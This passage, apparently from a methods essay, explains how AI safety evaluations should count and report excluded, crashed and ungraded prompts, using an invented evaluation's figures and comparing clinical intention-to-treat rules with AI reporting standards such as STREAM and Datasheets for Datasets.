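| Grade the responses (no grade) | 2,600 | 60 | 2,540 |

The grader finds 127 unsafe responses, so the published rate is 127/2,540, or 5.0%. Without the table, a reader wouldn't know that this rate covers only about half of the prompts the evaluators collected.

The order of the filters affects the counts. A French prompt that is also a duplicate counts as a language removal here, but it would count as a duplicate if the duplicate filter ran first. Evaluators should therefore list the filters in the order they used them.

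Readers can also use the table to calculate worst-case bounds. Of the 2,800 prompts the evaluators ran, 260 have no score. The true unsafe rate for the 2,800 is 4.5% if all 260 responses were safe and 13.8% if all were unsafe.

Evaluators can narrow that range by following up on the missing cases. Human graders in the study by Jain and colleagues took a little over two minutes per comment. At that pace, one person could review the 110 unreadable responses and the 60 ungraded ones within a working day. If the reviewer could grade all 170, only the 90 crashes would still be missing, and the gap between the bounds would shrink from 9.3 percentage points to 3.2.

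### Running a sample of the removed prompts

The 2,200 prompts removed before the run are a bigger problem. If we count them as missing too, the unsafe rate for all 5,000 could be anywhere from 2.5% to 51.7%. But the evaluators still have these prompts and can run some of them.

Suppose they draw 200 of the 2,200 at random, run them under the same settings and find 30 unsafe responses, or 15%. The estimate for the whole pool is then

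$$\frac{2{,}800\times 0.05+2{,}200\times 0.15}{5{,}000}=\frac{140+330}{5{,}000}=9.4\%$$

This is almost twice the published rate. Random variation in the sample of 200 gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 12%.

The estimate assumes that the 5.0% rate holds for all 2,800 prompts, including the 260 with no score. Replacing that assumption with worst-case bounds gives a range of 9.1% to 14.3%. The estimate also assumes that the removed prompts were valid and that someone could grade all 200 responses correctly. The evaluators may have removed some of these prompts because they were hard to grade, so grading the responses may require a speaker of another language or a higher length limit.

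The evaluators also need to decide whether to count duplicates. They should count them if they want to measure how often the model fails in real use and the pool reflects that use. If they want to test each distinct request once, they should exclude the 1,400 duplicates and estimate the rate for the remaining 3,600 prompts. The sample of 200 would contain about 127 duplicates and 73 other prompts. The estimate for the 3,600 would range from 3.9%, which is below the published rate, if all 30 unsafe responses came from duplicates, to about 13% if none did. The evaluators therefore have to record which filter removed each prompt to know which responses to include in the estimate.

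A simple random sample would include only about 18 of the very long prompts. If nine of those led to unsafe responses, the 95% interval for that group would run from 26% to 74%. It would be better to draw, say, 70 prompts from each of the three groups, then weight each group's unsafe rate by the number of prompts the filter removed from that group.

Sampling can also show that a filter did not make the model look safer. If only four of the 200 prompts had led to unsafe responses, the estimate for the whole pool would be 3.7%, and the cleaning would have made the model look less safe than it was.

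However, a sample of 200 is too small to measure rare failures reliably. In *Chain of Risk*, GPT-OSS-20B leaked unsafe reasoning on 0.02% of prompts. If Li and colleagues ran 200 of their removed prompts and found no leaks, the leak rate among all the removed prompts could still be as high as 1.5%, or 75 times the published rate. They would need to run thousands of removed prompts to rule out a serious error.

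### Intention-to-treat

Trial researchers also have a principle for deciding whom to count, called intention-to-treat. Some patients stop taking a drug because it makes them ill, and leaving them out would make the drug look better. *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* (Chaplin and Dwan, 2024) describes two parts of the approach. Researchers analyse patients in their originally assigned groups, whatever treatment they received, and measure the outcome for everyone assigned.

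In an evaluation, this means every prompt on the final list stays in the denominator for the model it was meant to test, even if there is a crash or the provider blocks the request. If a second model answers a blocked request, as can happen with Claude Fable 5, the answer counts towards the combined system that the evaluator set out to test.

When an outcome is missing, clinical trial researchers sometimes assume that the treatment failed. Evaluators can't apply one such rule to every test, because the cautious assumption depends on what the test measures. The cautious choice is to count a missing response as unsafe in a test of harmful requests, and a missing attempt as a success in a test of hacking ability.

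Intention-to-treat also starts when researchers assign patients to groups, so it doesn't cover people they excluded earlier. In the invented evaluation, it would keep the 260 unscored prompts but not the 2,200 that the filters removed. It also has no exception for broken items. Unlike patients, test questions can have wrong answer keys, and keeping those questions in the score would only add error.

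The term "intention-to-treat" is ambiguous even in medicine. Chaplin and Dwan note that some researchers use it when they follow only one of the two principles, and that "modified" intention-to-treat has no consistent definition. An evaluator who uses the term should also write out the rule.

### What else to record

The flow table leaves out the rules themselves and how the evaluators chose them. A fuller record for the invented evaluation could have these entries:

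| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and threshold | Two prompts are duplicates if their single-word Jaccard similarity is 0.8 or more; keep the longer one |
| When the evaluators fixed it | 3 March, before running any model |
| Later changes | None |
| Coverage by model and category | Model A: 91% of all prompts run, 40% of weapons prompts |
| Treatment of each failure | Refusal by the model: safe. Crash: retry once, then missing. Unreadable response or no grade: missing |
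| Main score | 5.0% of scored responses |
| Alternative scores | 4.5% to 13.8% of prompts run; about 9.4% of prompts collected |

Reporting coverage for each category can reveal a gap that overall coverage doesn't show. If all 60 ungraded responses came from a category of 100 prompts about weapons, the grader would have scored at most 40% of that category, even though overall coverage was 91%. Evaluators should put the number of scored cases beside each average, as the Manacá team now does.

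Software can collect much of this automatically. Inspect has standard codes for badly formatted answers, refusals, empty responses, failed graders and failed scoring programs, and it counts unscored cases. But UK AISI explains that a scoring program can also return nothing, which leaves no entry and doesn't add to the unscored count. Evaluators should therefore calculate coverage from the number of prompts they meant to run.

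The date matters because evaluators who have seen the results can choose a rule that improves them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem that arises when evaluators adjust prompts and settings. This guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends making the adjustments on a "tuning" set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, and using the rest only for the final result. The same split would work for cleaning rules. Evaluators could try different similarity thresholds on the tuning set, then apply the chosen one unchanged to the rest.

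### What existing standards require

Most standards for AI evaluations require less detail about exclusions than CONSORT does. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), for example, is a widely used set of questions for people who publish datasets. The questions cover how many items the dataset contains, whether it is a sample from a larger set, any cleaning (including "removal of instances"), and whether the creators kept the raw data. They don't cover how many items the creators removed.

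Two datasheets show how much reports of removed data can vary. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese test of ethical understanding, reports removing items with "split evaluations" but gives no number there. These may have been among the hardest items in the dataset. The raw data is available on request, so an outsider could recover the count. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), a set of difficult images, reports removing 370 images and lists the eight labels involved, explaining that images with those labels often belonged to more than one class.

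In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) created 46 criteria for judging benchmarks. They include whether developers documented how they built the benchmark and collected the data, but there is no separate criterion for exclusions. The researchers also advise developers to give a benchmark a new version label after minor changes such as removing faulty prompts. This isn't one of the criteria, so a benchmark can get full marks without it.

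The STREAM standard comes closer to requiring a count. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer has to state how many items it ran. If it used only part of a longer test, it must also give the original number of items and explain how it chose the subset to get full credit. This information has to be in the model report itself, not just in a linked repository.

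STREAM is less strict about cases lost later. Developers have to explain how they handled ambiguous questions, but not how many they dropped. Its summary checklist has no question about the number of crashed or ungraded runs. Some sample answers do include counts. In one, three graders discuss each disagreement for up to 15 minutes and exclude the question if they can't agree, which removes 7% of responses. That disclosure is clear, but it doesn't show how the score would change if the excluded responses were included.

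The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs from the target model and the grader, to record what they changed in the test and why, and to sort failures into categories. An auditor could count the missing cases from those logs, but evaluators don't have to publish the count. The guidance also excludes red-teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and tests of agents, although the Network notes that many of the practices apply to agents too. Much of the evidence about missing safety results comes from these excluded tests.

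This guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to analyze and report results, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to publish exclusion counts.

According to the International Network, an appendix to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the result holds in real conditions) and reproducibility. The Network's summary doesn't mention exclusion counts, but an evaluator who withheld them would have trouble demonstrating reproducibility, because nobody else could rebuild the same set of cases.

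| Standard | Required information about exclusions | Requires a count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopewell and colleagues (clinical trials) | Losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons | Yes |
| Gebru and colleagues | A description of any removal | No |
| Reuel and colleagues | General documentation of how developers built the test | No |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Items run, items in the original test and how the developer chose the subset | Yes, for subsets, but not for failed runs |
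| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Full logs, changes to the test and types of failure | No |

There seems to be no survey of how often AI evaluation papers report their exclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) comes close. It compares developers' reports with the STREAM reporting standard, but covers only chemical and biological tests. Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks and found that most didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. Beyer and colleagues criticise how jailbreaking papers document their choice of prompts, but don't say how many papers do this badly.

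### Cost

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers often prepare model reports under severe time pressure, so every new requirement takes time from other safety work. The researchers tried to limit the extra work by asking mostly about things developers already do, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Counting exclusions should also take little effort, because a filter can print the number of prompts it removed.

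Running a sample of the removed cases takes more work, but usually not much compared with the evaluation. Running 200 removed prompts on all 15 models in *Chain of Risk* would add 3,000 responses to the existing 615,000, or about 0.5%. The added work would be much greater for agents that take hours to finish a task, or for responses that only experts can grade. An evaluator who can't run a sample can still publish the counts and keep the removed cases for someone else to test.

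### Privacy and dangerous content

Some removed prompts contain private information. WildChat, one of the sources for *Chain of Risk*, consists of real conversations, and people may have a right to have their messages deleted. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators whether people can withdraw their consent. If someone does, the evaluators may have to delete the text, but they can normally report that one prompt was removed for this reason. Reporting very small categories could identify someone, so evaluators may need to combine them.

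Publishing the prompts removed from a test about weapons could help someone build one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes leading AI developers, divides information into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public tier includes the method of analysis and a study's limitations, the tier for trusted networks includes in-depth evaluation methods, and the most restricted tier includes private datasets. The tier for some information can also depend on the results.

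Exclusion counts would fit best in the public tier, and the removed prompts in the private one. The exact exclusion rules are harder to place. If a report states that no prompt over 6,000 words was tested, attackers learn where a weakness might have gone unnoticed. The evaluators could instead publish the number of long prompts they removed and give the cut-off only to the independent body. Readers would then have to trust that body to judge whether the cut-off was reasonable.

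### Wide bounds and too many figures

The range of 2.5% to 51.7% is wide because nearly half of the prompts have no result, and publishing only 5.0% doesn't supply the missing results. A developer might reasonably object that a range this wide is no use to anyone making a decision. The sample of 200 supplies some of the missing results, though it requires a few assumptions, which readers can check. Bounds don't need to cover prompts outside the test's stated scope, such as French prompts in a test of English.

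Publishing several scores could make it easier to quote them selectively. In the invented evaluation, a developer could advertise the 4.5% and a critic could quote the 13.8%. Temkit's study of graders had a milder version of this problem, since the effect was statistically significant in 10 or 11 of the 12 models, depending on which duplicate results were kept.

Evaluators can limit selective reporting by choosing one main score before they see any results. Hopewell and colleagues require trial researchers to label each additional analysis as planned or added later, and to give reasons for important changes to the plan. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their method before collecting data. Evaluators may still have good reasons to depart from a plan, because it can't anticipate every kind of failure. If they list the change and also report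 the score under the original rule, readers can see how much the change affected the score.
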